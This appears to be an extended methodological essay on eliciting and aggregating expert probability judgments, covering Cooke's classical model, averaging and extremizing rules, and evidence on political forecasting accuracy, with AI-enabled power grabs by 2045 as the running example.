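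Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the questions that the organisers had used to set the weights. Its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting. This in-sample comparison favours performance weighting, because the organisers chose the weights to do well on those questions.

Because the answers to target questions rarely become known, Colson and Cooke used cross-validation for a fairer test. For a study with ten calibration questions, they set the weights on eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But its typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times, and results varied considerably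 between studies. It scored more than seven times as high as equal weighting in a study of human error by flight crews, but less than half as high in a study of surgery.

On the held-back questions, performance weighting had lower statistical accuracy than equal weighting, which Colson and Cooke call an out-of-sample penalty. Performance weighting still did better overall because its distributions contained about twice as much information.

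Cooke and his co-authors later extended the comparison to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting on held-back questions in 42 of the 49. Average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. Cooke and his colleagues consider this a small loss in return for more information, since a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, and doubling the information roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

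That trade-off seems good for most engineering problems. It is less obviously good for a catastrophe, where the decision may depend on unlikely outcomes. If one of ten panellists gives a disaster a 30% chance, equal weighting makes the combined probability at least 3%. Performance weighting may give her estimate no weight. That would be an improvement if she scored badly because of poor judgment, but a serious loss if she was just unlucky on ten questions.

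Many organisers ask experts only for a best guess and average the guesses. When Cooke and colleagues did this with the experts' medians in the 49 studies, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the most refined form of performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as with an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions. So most of the improvement came from asking for distributions and averaging those, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives another reason to distrust averages of best guesses. Their errors appear to include so many extreme values that adding more experts may not make the average stabilise.

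How much performance weighting helps depends mainly on the best expert on the panel. In studies where that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting on held-back questions, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions mattered less. So if organisers think no one on the panel will be very good at judging AI-enabled power grabs, they should expect little benefit from weighting.

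### Criticisms and replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to test the model on questions that had not been used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng extended his test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage in a larger set of 40.

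Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and gives the example of a coin toss. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, which leaves a forecast of only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Each test therefore gives too much weight to whichever expert did worst on the removed question.

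The example shows that Clemen's test is unfair, but also how far a single answer can move the weights, which is a concern for anyone relying on one panel. The later results are better evidence for the model because the tests behind them held back a fifth of the questions instead of one. They would be more persuasive if they came from researchers with no stake in the method. Cooke co-wrote both of the large comparisons, although the code for them came from another team.

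#### Are some experts really better?

A more basic question is whether good scores reflect skill or luck. If differences between experts are mostly noise, weighting people by their scores is pointless. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested this in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. For each question, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers among imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the differences were only noise, two or three studies should have had a higher average statistical accuracy than 95% of their scrambled versions, but 20 did.

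This is strong evidence that, within one study, some people are consistently better than others at this task across questions. The test does not show that ten questions are enough to identify them.

#### Too few questions

Organisers usually ask 10 to 15 calibration questions, and the weights can depend heavily on which ones they choose. In a study of future sea-level rise, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13. Eight experts received some weight in at least one calculation. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

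Colson and Cooke reply that the weights change much less once the calculation includes at least 70% of the questions, and that accuracy scores differ so widely between experts that even ten questions can separate the best from the worst. In the 33 studies, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Their reply is a good defence of using the scores to tell Eva from Felix, but a weaker defence of using them to choose between two good experts, who might well disagree about the target question.

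Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate any particular set of weights. This matters for political catastrophes because a government asking about AI-enabled power grabs might run only one panel, whereas a nuclear regulator may use many over the years and gain on average. De Nooy's tests on the same 49 studies suggest that organisers can make a panel's results more stable by recruiting more experts, since removing one changed the results less when the panel was larger. Asking more calibration questions helped some weighting schemes but made no clear difference to others.

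#### The scoring rule

Other critics object that statistical accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. A proper rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honesty on every forecast. The classical model scores an expert only on a whole set of answers, and honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only as the set becomes large, so with ten questions the guarantee is approximate.

Cooke uses another coin example to defend scoring whole sets of forecasts. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total Brier score after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the total does not show when her forecasts are badly wrong. The classical model would detect the mismatch between her forecasts and the outcomes. This is an advantage when checking one expert's forecasts against outcomes, but it is less decisive when comparing experts, because a colleague who had said 90% would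 have earned a much better Brier score after 100 heads.

#### No guarantee for a given panel

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, added performance weights to a study in which 58 people used the IDEA protocol to forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the percentage of coral that would bleach. They found that the weights can improve a panel's judgments but that nobody can know beforehand whether they will. They noted that equal weighting is simpler and already works well, and left decision-makers to judge whether the extra work is justified.

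Organisers usually calculate both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations and keep whichever has the higher combined score on the calibration questions. Hemming and colleagues see the main benefit as having evidence for the choice. But the comparison is biased towards performance weighting if organisers use the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. As a better safeguard, Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers may want to choose equal weighting if the performance weights do well on the original questions but score lower than equal weighting on held-back ones.

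#### Questions that share a surprise

Scores also depend on which questions the organisers choose, and related questions are a particular problem. Suppose they ask about deaths in political violence next year in ten neighbouring countries. A regional war then breaks out, and all ten figures exceed the experts' highest values. An expert who was wrong only about the war looks as if she had been wrong ten times.

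Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulates how related seed questions distort experts' calibration scores. Up to 68% of perfectly accurate experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. His remedy is to calculate how many independent questions a related set is equivalent to. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent questions.

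In the simplest version of the correction, organisers replace N with this smaller number in the formula for T. If the ten questions that Eva and Felix answered counted as only five, Felix's statistical accuracy would rise from 0.000005 to about 0.003, and Eva's would rise to 0.93. Her weight would then be about 140 times his instead of 80,000 times. Eva would still rank above Felix, but the order of experts with closer scores can change. When Calleo re-analysed 45 published studies, assuming that their questions counted as between half and four-fifths of their actual number, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

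Cooke anticipates part of this objection in his supplement. He argues that users of a study want independence, since a good expert should not need to learn from the early answers to get the later ones right. That explains why he penalises experts who repeat the same mistake. It doesn't answer the objection for the regional war, because the experts see none of the ten answers until it is too late to revise.

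### The problem of yes-or-no targets

The classical model was made for quantities such as a temperature or a number of infections, but the target question about power grabs has only two possible answers. The answer is 1 if a seizure happens before 2045 and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who gives a seizure a 4% chance is 96% sure that the answer is 0, so her 5%, 50% and 95% values are all 0. A colleague who gives it a 0.01% chance also answers 0 for all three. The organisers would receive identical forms, even though the first expert thinks a seizure is 400 times as likely as the second does.

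Small whole numbers cause a similar problem. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number she can give for her 5% value is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A question about how many democracies will fall to an AI-enabled power grab by 2045 would raise the same problem, because most panellists would probably give zero as their middle value.

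Organisers could ask instead for the year in which the first such seizure will happen, which is a quantity. The probability of a seizure before 2045 then follows from the combined distribution. But an expert who gives 2060 as her 5% value has said only that the chance of a seizure before 2060 is 5%, not how that chance is divided among the years before then. If the organisers spread it evenly from 2027, as the model does, they get about 2.7% by 2045. That figure depends partly on the assumption of an even spread, and the organisers cannot tell from her answers whether it should be 1% or 4%. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance that no seizure will ever happen cannot give a 95% value.

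Organisers could also ask about an imagined group: of 1,000 democracies in the same position as this one, how many would suffer a seizure within 20 years? Here 3, 20 and 90 would be a sensible answer. Cooke and colleagues recommend thought experiments like this, which are possible in principle but not in practice, because describing one forces organisers to say exactly what they mean. Calibration questions could ask for real frequencies in the same format, such as the number of countries in a given group that had a coup attempt in a given decade. The weakness is that experts have to decide what the 1,000 democracies have in common. If they all face the same AI systems, a seizure in one makes a seizure in the next much more likely, and the answer could be close to either 0 or 1,000.

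The most natural use of the model is probably for quantities on which the risk depends. Political scientists could estimate how many officers would have to cooperate for a president to hold the capital for a week. AI specialists could estimate what share of an army's units will be able to operate without human soldiers in 2035, or how many months a secret loyalty would remain hidden from auditors. Hanea and Nane suggest considering separate panels, each with its own calibration questions, when a problem crosses disciplines. (Finding suitable calibration questions for power grabs is a problem of its own.)

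Panels could answer such questions in the form the model requires, but somebody still has to turn the answers into a probability. If a seizure needs 40 officers and machines can replace half the army, somebody must still judge how likely it is that anyone will try and succeed, which is again a yes-or-no question. The quantities also affect one another, since an army that relies on machines may need fewer willing officers. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) covers how experts can judge such connections, using terrorism risk in insurance as its example.

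Experts who earn high weights on quantities may not deserve them when they give probabilities for a power grab. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill at one type of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

Yes-or-no calibration questions with Brier scores would match the target's format, but Hemming and colleagues say nobody has developed the Brier score into a formal weighting scheme. In related work with AI systems instead of human experts, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke-style weights to language models that assign probabilities to possible answers. The weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on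 every measure.

### Uses in politics and security

Several panels have used the model for political and security questions, though none of the 49 studies has coups or AI as its listed subject. The list includes a study of political violence with 16 experts and 21 calibration questions, one of geopolitics with nine experts and 16 questions, and one of terrorism with seven experts and ten questions. *Structured Expert Judgement in Adversarial Risk Assessment* (Werner and Ismail, 2021) applies the model to geopolitical risk for insurers, who need quantities to set prices. *Geopolitical risk assessment* (Werner, 2018) includes the full protocol and answers from a session in London in March 2017, where underwriters and terrorism experts assessed future terrorism risk.

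These examples show that specialists in political danger are willing to give ranges and let organisers score them. But when Cooke and colleagues ranked the studies by the statistical accuracy of each one's best expert, the political violence study came near the bottom and the terrorism study was in the lowest quarter. The political violence study may have scored low partly because it had many questions, which makes the test stricter, and partly because some questions overlapped. Calleo examined three social-science studies, including one on political violence and one on terrorism and conflict, and estimated that their 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

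The terrorism study had only ten questions, so its low ranking is harder to attribute to test length. The expert with the highest combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.02. Equal weighting of all seven experts reached 0.06, and performance weighting reached 0.39 on the questions used to set the weights. On held-back questions, the combined score for performance weighting was still about a third higher than for equal weighting. Performance weighting can therefore help even a panel with no accurate members, at least on questions similar to those used to set the weights.

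## How are the experts' answers combined?

Suppose that in the final round, five experts put the probability of an AI-enabled power grab in a certain country before 2045 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The ministry that paid for the panel wants one figure, and the organisers could justify reporting 7.3%, 1.6% or 1%.

The 7.3% is the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

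p̄ = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The 1% is the median, the middle answer when the organisers put them in order. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The organisers turn every answer into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o)

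This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so it is also called log-odds averaging. Organisers who have performance weights can use them in either kind of mean.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the expert who said 0.1% | Without the expert who said 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Median | 1% | 3% | 0.75% |

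Switching from the median to the mean multiplies the combined estimate by seven. Removing any one expert changes it by a factor of about four at most, and a new panel whose members each gave estimates twice as high would only double the mean and the median. Organisers should therefore think at least as carefully about the rule for combining answers as about which experts to invite, and they should announce the rule before they see the answers.

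The choice of method matters this much only because the event is rare. If the five answers were 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%, the mean would be 42%, the median 40% and the geometric mean of odds 41%.

When probabilities are small, the largest answer dominates the arithmetic mean. Here, the expert who said 30% contributes six of the 7.3 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to the smallest answers. If the most sceptical panellist had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would still be 7.3%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.4%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others said. Analysts of forecasting tournaments sometimes avoid this by changing every 0% to 1%. That does little harm on ordinary political questions, but on this panel it would raise a 0% from the most sceptical panellist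 to the median answer.

### What the experts know in common

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one of five experts has taken all the evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and the organisers can't tell which expert is the informed one. Each has a one-in-five chance of being that expert, so the probability of the event is the mean of the five answers.

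The post also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%, even when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Suppose there are three such outcomes, and each of three experts gives a different one 50% and the other two 25% each. Log-odds averaging gives every outcome 32.5%, a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third. This would be a nuisance for organisers who ask about several routes to a power grab and then want a total. They could rescale the figures, as one commenter suggests, but then the probability of one route would depend on which other routes they had asked about.

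Another commenter gives a counterexample in which nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Someone replies with a case where the estimates are split in a similar way. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and nine of them work out from the sequence's length that the chance must be tiny. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The organisers of a panel on power grabs have to read the reasons of the expert who said 30% to tell whether she is more like the person who overestimated the lottery odds or the one who looked up the sequence.

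Log-odds averaging instead treats each expert as having some evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that an expert's log odds are the log odds she started with plus the strength of her evidence. The average is therefore what an expert with an average amount of evidence would believe. But if the five experts have found out different things, it is unclear why their evidence should be averaged rather than added up.

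The best way to combine experts' forecasts depends on how much of their evidence they share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees the flip should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they each saw a different flip of that coin, and both flips landed heads, the best combined forecast is 4/5. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

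The difference can be enormous for a rare event. Suppose all five panellists started at 0.1% and based their answers on entirely separate evidence. Combining that evidence gives a probability of 99.9%, although none of them went above 30%. That figure isn't credible, because people who study AI-enabled power grabs have mostly read the same few reports. But it shows how much information averaging can lose if the experts know different things.

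### What forecasting tournaments show

The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts from thousands of people in a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research branch. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used the project's yes-or-no questions to compare ways of combining answers. For untrained forecasters 30 days before the outcome, taking the arithmetic mean reduced random error, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07, but it also worsened the score by about 0.02, partly because the mean was too close to 50%. A forecaster whose best estimate would be 2% can err upwards by 20 percentage points but downwards by at most two, so random errors pull the mean up.

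The median reduced this bias. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds removed it almost entirely. Satopää and colleagues suggest considering that approach instead of the mean or median. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report a similar pattern on the forecasting website Metaculus, where medians and log-odds averages did better than the arithmetic mean on single yes-or-no questions.

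These results favour the panel's 1% or 1.6% over its 7.3%, but only weakly, because the tournament questions stayed open for 180 days at most and the Brier score hardly penalises errors on rare events. A rule that overstated the probability of every rare event sevenfold could still win a tournament by doing well on events with mid-range probabilities.

### Extremizing

Some forecasters take an average and then push it away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

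t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Extremizing multiplies the log odds of the combined forecast by a factor a, which moves the probability away from 50% when a is above 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) justifies this on the grounds that random error pulls forecasts towards the middle and that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. If several people with different evidence each say 60%, somebody who had all of that evidence could be much more confident. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because averaging doesn't combine the forecasters' information.

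Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions from the tournament's first year. For forecasters who rated themselves as more expert, the best value of a for the mean was 2.43, which improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. The less expert group needed more extremizing, with a best value of 3.08, and its score improved from 0.196 to 0.139, which was better than the more expert group's. Baron and colleagues chose a to fit the same questions on which they report the scores, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the method works.

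With a = 2.43, the panel's mean of 7.3% would become 0.2%. But pushing the forecast away from 50% is wrong if nobody ever thought the event was as likely as not. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) argues for pushing it away from the prior, the probability that the experts shared before they saw separate evidence. The intuition, given in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), is that every expert's forecast already includes some weight on the prior, and the combined forecast needs that weight only once.

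*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined answer should be 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the answer should be 50%.

The same happens with the panel's estimate of 1.6%. If the organisers set a at 1.5, pushing the estimate away from 50% lowers it to 0.2%, but pushing it away from a prior of 0.1% raises it to 6.2%. The correction can therefore cut the estimate to an eighth or nearly quadruple it, and experts have no agreed prior for an unprecedented event.

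Extremizing also makes less sense after a discussion. Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate method that usually pushes the average away from 50%. It worked best overall for people who had worked alone, but it did worse than stretched-scale averaging when nearly everyone in the crowd was on the same team. Teammates have already shared what they know, so their remaining differences are mostly noise. Members of a Delphi panel have read one another's reasons too. Forecasters are also unlikely to have very different information about distant events, because the news that some of them would know and others wouldn't hasn't happened yet. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends extremizing by default, but for forecasts of a power grab in 2045, organisers would do better to leave the average alone.

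### Dividing the question between two kinds of expert

So far every panellist has answered the whole question. With a mixed panel, the organisers can instead ask AI researchers whether the necessary capability will exist, and political scientists whether somebody would try to use it and whether institutions would hold. For power grabs that depend on the capability, the probability is a product:

P(power grab) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(S | C, T)

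C means that AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials exist by the deadline. T means that someone tries to use them to seize the state, and S means that the attempt succeeds. The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of an attempt if the capability exists.

If one group's answers are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 1%. If another group's are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the product is 12%. The results differ twelvefold because the second group's answers are all higher, and multiplying them compounds the differences. No answer is more than three times its counterpart, so a reader who compared the answers one at a time might think that the two groups broadly agreed.

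The conditions are easy to get wrong. People tend to launch coups when they expect to win, so the attempts that happen should succeed more often than randomly chosen plots would. A political scientist who estimates the third term from how well an army could resist a randomly chosen plot would probably set it too low.

#### Averaging before multiplying

Suppose two panellists each answer every part, with the attempt and its success merged into one conditional probability. The first thinks the capability is very likely but a successful seizure very unlikely even with it, and answers 0.9 and 0.02. The second answers 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying each panellist's answers gives probabilities of 1.8% and 5% for a power grab, with a mean of 3.4%. If the organisers average each part first, they get 0.5 and 0.26, and the product is 13%, more than twice the more worried panellist's probability.

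The gap is the covariance between the two sets of answers, which measures how far they move together:

mean of products = product of means + covariance

Here the covariance is −0.096, since the panellist with the higher answer on capability has the lower one on seizure. This may well be because people understand the capability differently. Someone who pictures good propaganda tools will think they are almost certain to arrive but unlikely to topple a government, while someone who pictures an army of robots will think the reverse. Averaging first then combines the propaganda tools' high probability of arriving with the robot army's high probability of toppling a government.

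When the panellists all answer the whole chain, the organisers should multiply each person's answers before averaging. But if each panellist is reliable only in their own field, the organisers should take the answer for each step from the relevant expert and multiply those. If the first panellist is the AI researcher and the second the coup scholar, they would multiply 0.9 by 0.5, which gives 45%. With the professions swapped, they would multiply 0.1 by 0.02, which gives 0.2%. The same four answers can therefore give anything from 0.2% to 45%, depending on whose answer the organisers trust for each step.

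Taking each part from a different group works only if both groups mean the same thing by C. The AI researchers could first write down what the systems can do, how many exist and who controls them. The political scientists could then answer assuming exactly those conditions.

### Errors that experts share

Averaging works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. Experts who read the same papers, attend the same conferences and work for the same few employers will make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of 12 experts have a correlation of 0.5, their mean is about as precise as the mean of two independent experts, and adding more experts whose errors are equally correlated would never make it more precise than that mean of two.

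Shared errors do more damage when probabilities are multiplied in a chain. The formula accounts for one event making another more likely, but not for experts misjudging all the events for the same reason. Suppose a popular scenario leads AI researchers to estimate twice the correct probability for the capability, and political scientists who have read it do the same for their two terms. The final figure is then eight times too high. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting people who learned about the subject in different ways, and by collecting first answers before anyone circulates a scenario.

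### When to publish the spread

A single figure is good enough when the answers form one cluster and the usual rules for combining them give similar results. Neither is true of the panel whose answers ranged from 0.1% to 30%. Its mean would justify spending about seven times as much on prevention as its median. The organisers should publish all five answers, the reasons for them, and the result of each rule.

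This matters even more when a panel splits into camps. If five experts say 0.5% and five say 20%, the mean is about 10%, which none of them believes. A ministry would learn more from being told what the camps disagree about, such as whether an army could run without willing soldiers, because it could commission research on that question.

There is a good case for using the arithmetic mean to set the ministry's budget, despite its tournament record. Expected losses are proportional to probability, so if any of the experts might be right, the mean is the right probability for calculating the expected loss. For example, a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30% justifies substantial spending by itself. If the expert who said 30% has plainly misunderstood the question, that argument fails and the median is safer.

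### A workshop on a government AI project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a mixed panel that answered a less alarming question. The organisers asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, somebody in the United States develops the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. A project counts only if the government decides when development starts and stops, and also obtains the finished system. Such a project could be legal, but who controls the strongest AI is relevant to power grabs.

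The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were specialists in US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies. They met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol. Before the discussion, the organisers showed them data on 35 earlier American technologies.

The central forecast was 34%, the arithmetic mean of the 11 participants' central estimates. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%. Every participant answered the whole question, rather than the two groups taking separate parts, and each answer had equal weight.

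Three more elaborate ways of combining the answers gave broadly similar results. That is reassuring for this question, where the averages were well away from zero, but we can infer little from it about rare events. One of the three methods initially assumed that every probability was equally likely, which pulled its results towards 50%. If most answers were below 5%, that pull could easily outweigh them.

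Participants also estimated the probability of five forms that the project might take, from a consortium of laboratories (14%) to legal compulsion of a single company (3%). The five averages add up to 34%. Seven of the 11 participants gave estimates that added up exactly to their overall figure for the project, three were off by one percentage point, and one was off by eight. Arithmetic means preserve these sums, whereas averaging log-odds would not have.

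Participants also estimated how likely it was that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led one. The average was 46%, and multiplying it by the average for a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project under such control. Several participants at first overlooked the condition that the government led the project, so their early answers were invalid. Because participants can miss even one condition, the organisers of a chain with three links should check that every panellist has understood each link.

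The discussion changed few minds. First estimates strongly predicted final ones (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the average width of participants' 90% ranges only went from 49 to 50 percentage points. The organisers had chosen IDEA partly because they thought a forced consensus would give a false sense of certainty.

The organisers published the 34% with an interval of 11% to 61%. Each participant gave a range that should, with 90% confidence, contain the answer of an ideally rational and well-informed forecaster. The organisers averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The resulting interval describes a typical participant's doubt and can hide disagreement between participants. Two people with ranges of 0–10% and 80–90% would get a joint range of 40–50%, which both think very unlikely to contain the right answer. Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging quantiles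 in this way instead of averaging whole distributions. One of the workshop's alternative methods averaged whole distributions, and its results were not dramatically different. The organisers also published each participant's forecasts.

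## How accurate are political experts as forecasters?

Every rule for combining experts' answers starts from their probabilities, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters. Researchers have compared many thousands of political forecasts with what later happened. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on how far ahead the forecasters had to look and whether they had ever learned how their earlier forecasts turned out.

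### Tetlock's experts and the simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts' forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the number at 28,000. Both counts may be right, because the questions had three possible answers, and 82,361 probabilities, at three per question, would come to about 27,500 questions.

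In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts about regions and subjects inside and outside their own fields. Most questions had an answer within one, three or five years. According to Collins, a typical question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three options. Tetlock compared their forecasts with those of non-experts and simple statistical rules.

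The experts did barely better than well-informed non-experts, if at all, and both groups did badly against simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past will continue. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. When asked whether things would get better, stay the same or get worse, the experts often did worse than if they had given each option a one-in-three chance.

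The experts may still have known something, because overconfidence can worsen a score by more than knowledge improves it. Suppose an expert always gives her favourite of three options 80% and the other two 10% each, and her favourite comes true half the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. If we add up the squared errors over the three options, so that lower is better, she averages 0.76, while someone who always gives each option one-third gets 0.67. If she had given the same favourites 50% and the others 25% each, she would have scored 0.63.

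Tetlock (2005) argues in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, that how experts think matters far more to their accuracy than what they think. Political leaning and school of thought did not separate the good forecasters from the bad ones. He borrows two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and explain the world with it, while foxes know many small things, draw on several traditions and put up with contradictions. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* mentions that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but they didn't beat the simple rules either.

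However, Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving a set of probabilities that added up to more than 100%. This seems a real danger on a panel about power grabs, because someone who can imagine six ways to seize power may give each one a reasonable-looking figure without noticing what the total implies.

Tschoegl and Armstrong see some value in hedgehogs. When Tschoegl forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, he noticed that his clients consulted forecasters with extreme views to learn how wide the range of possible outcomes was. As a rule of thumb, he and Armstrong suggest in their review averaging the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. This works for a growth rate, where the two hedgehogs roughly cancel out, but less well for a rare event, where the pessimist would dominate the average.

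Tetlock also recorded what experts said after they had been wrong. Some claimed that the event had almost happened, or that it hadn't happened yet. His opening chapter notes that some supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq insisted the missing weapons would still turn up. An expert who wrongly predicts an AI-enabled power grab by 2045 could make the same excuses if the question was loosely worded.

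*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses Tetlock's data, calls his findings complex and says that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts performed. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins mentions, also thinks that Tetlock may treat experts too harshly. Part of the problem is that a study like this needs questions whose three options are all plausible, so an expert gets no credit for the many things she knows won't happen.

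The simple rules are also limited, because a rule that always predicts no change gives an unprecedented event a probability of zero every year until it happens. So Tetlock's study is a good reason to distrust confident experts on power grabs, but it doesn't provide a rule that could replace them.

### Should experts supply facts instead of forecasts?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models, accepts Tetlock's findings and says they should have surprised nobody. He argues in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that expertise consists of knowing an unusual number of facts, and that experts' training doesn't teach them to turn those facts into predictions. He would ask experts only for the facts and leave the prediction to a model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on one another's choices.

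His model simulates the bargaining over a decision, using experts' judgments of who has a stake in it, what each of them wants, how much influence they have and how much they care. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, compared the model's forecasts with those of the experts who had supplied its data. Both pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model's forecasts were exactly right in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts' were.

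Tetlock was impressed, but he had two doubts. A high success rate means little if the questions are easy, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix. And individual experts are easy to beat, since the average of their answers usually does better than they do. Bueno de Mesquita replied to the first doubt by listing hard questions his models had handled, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

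To address the second doubt, he compared his model with a rule that predicts no change. Using 1980 data on about 100 countries, the model predicted how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. The no-change rule was more accurate during the 1980s, but the model was generally more accurate after 1990.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The inputs all came from 1980, but Bueno de Mesquita published this version of the model in 2009, when he already knew how the Cold War had ended. Many countries became more democratic around 1990, so any model that tended to predict more democracy would probably have started to outperform the no-change rule then. The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011), arguing that published forecasts aren't an open contest when the author chooses the topic and timing, because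 rivals can't know what to forecast or when. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *The Tests Are Underway* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that academics could use his software for free and run such contests themselves.

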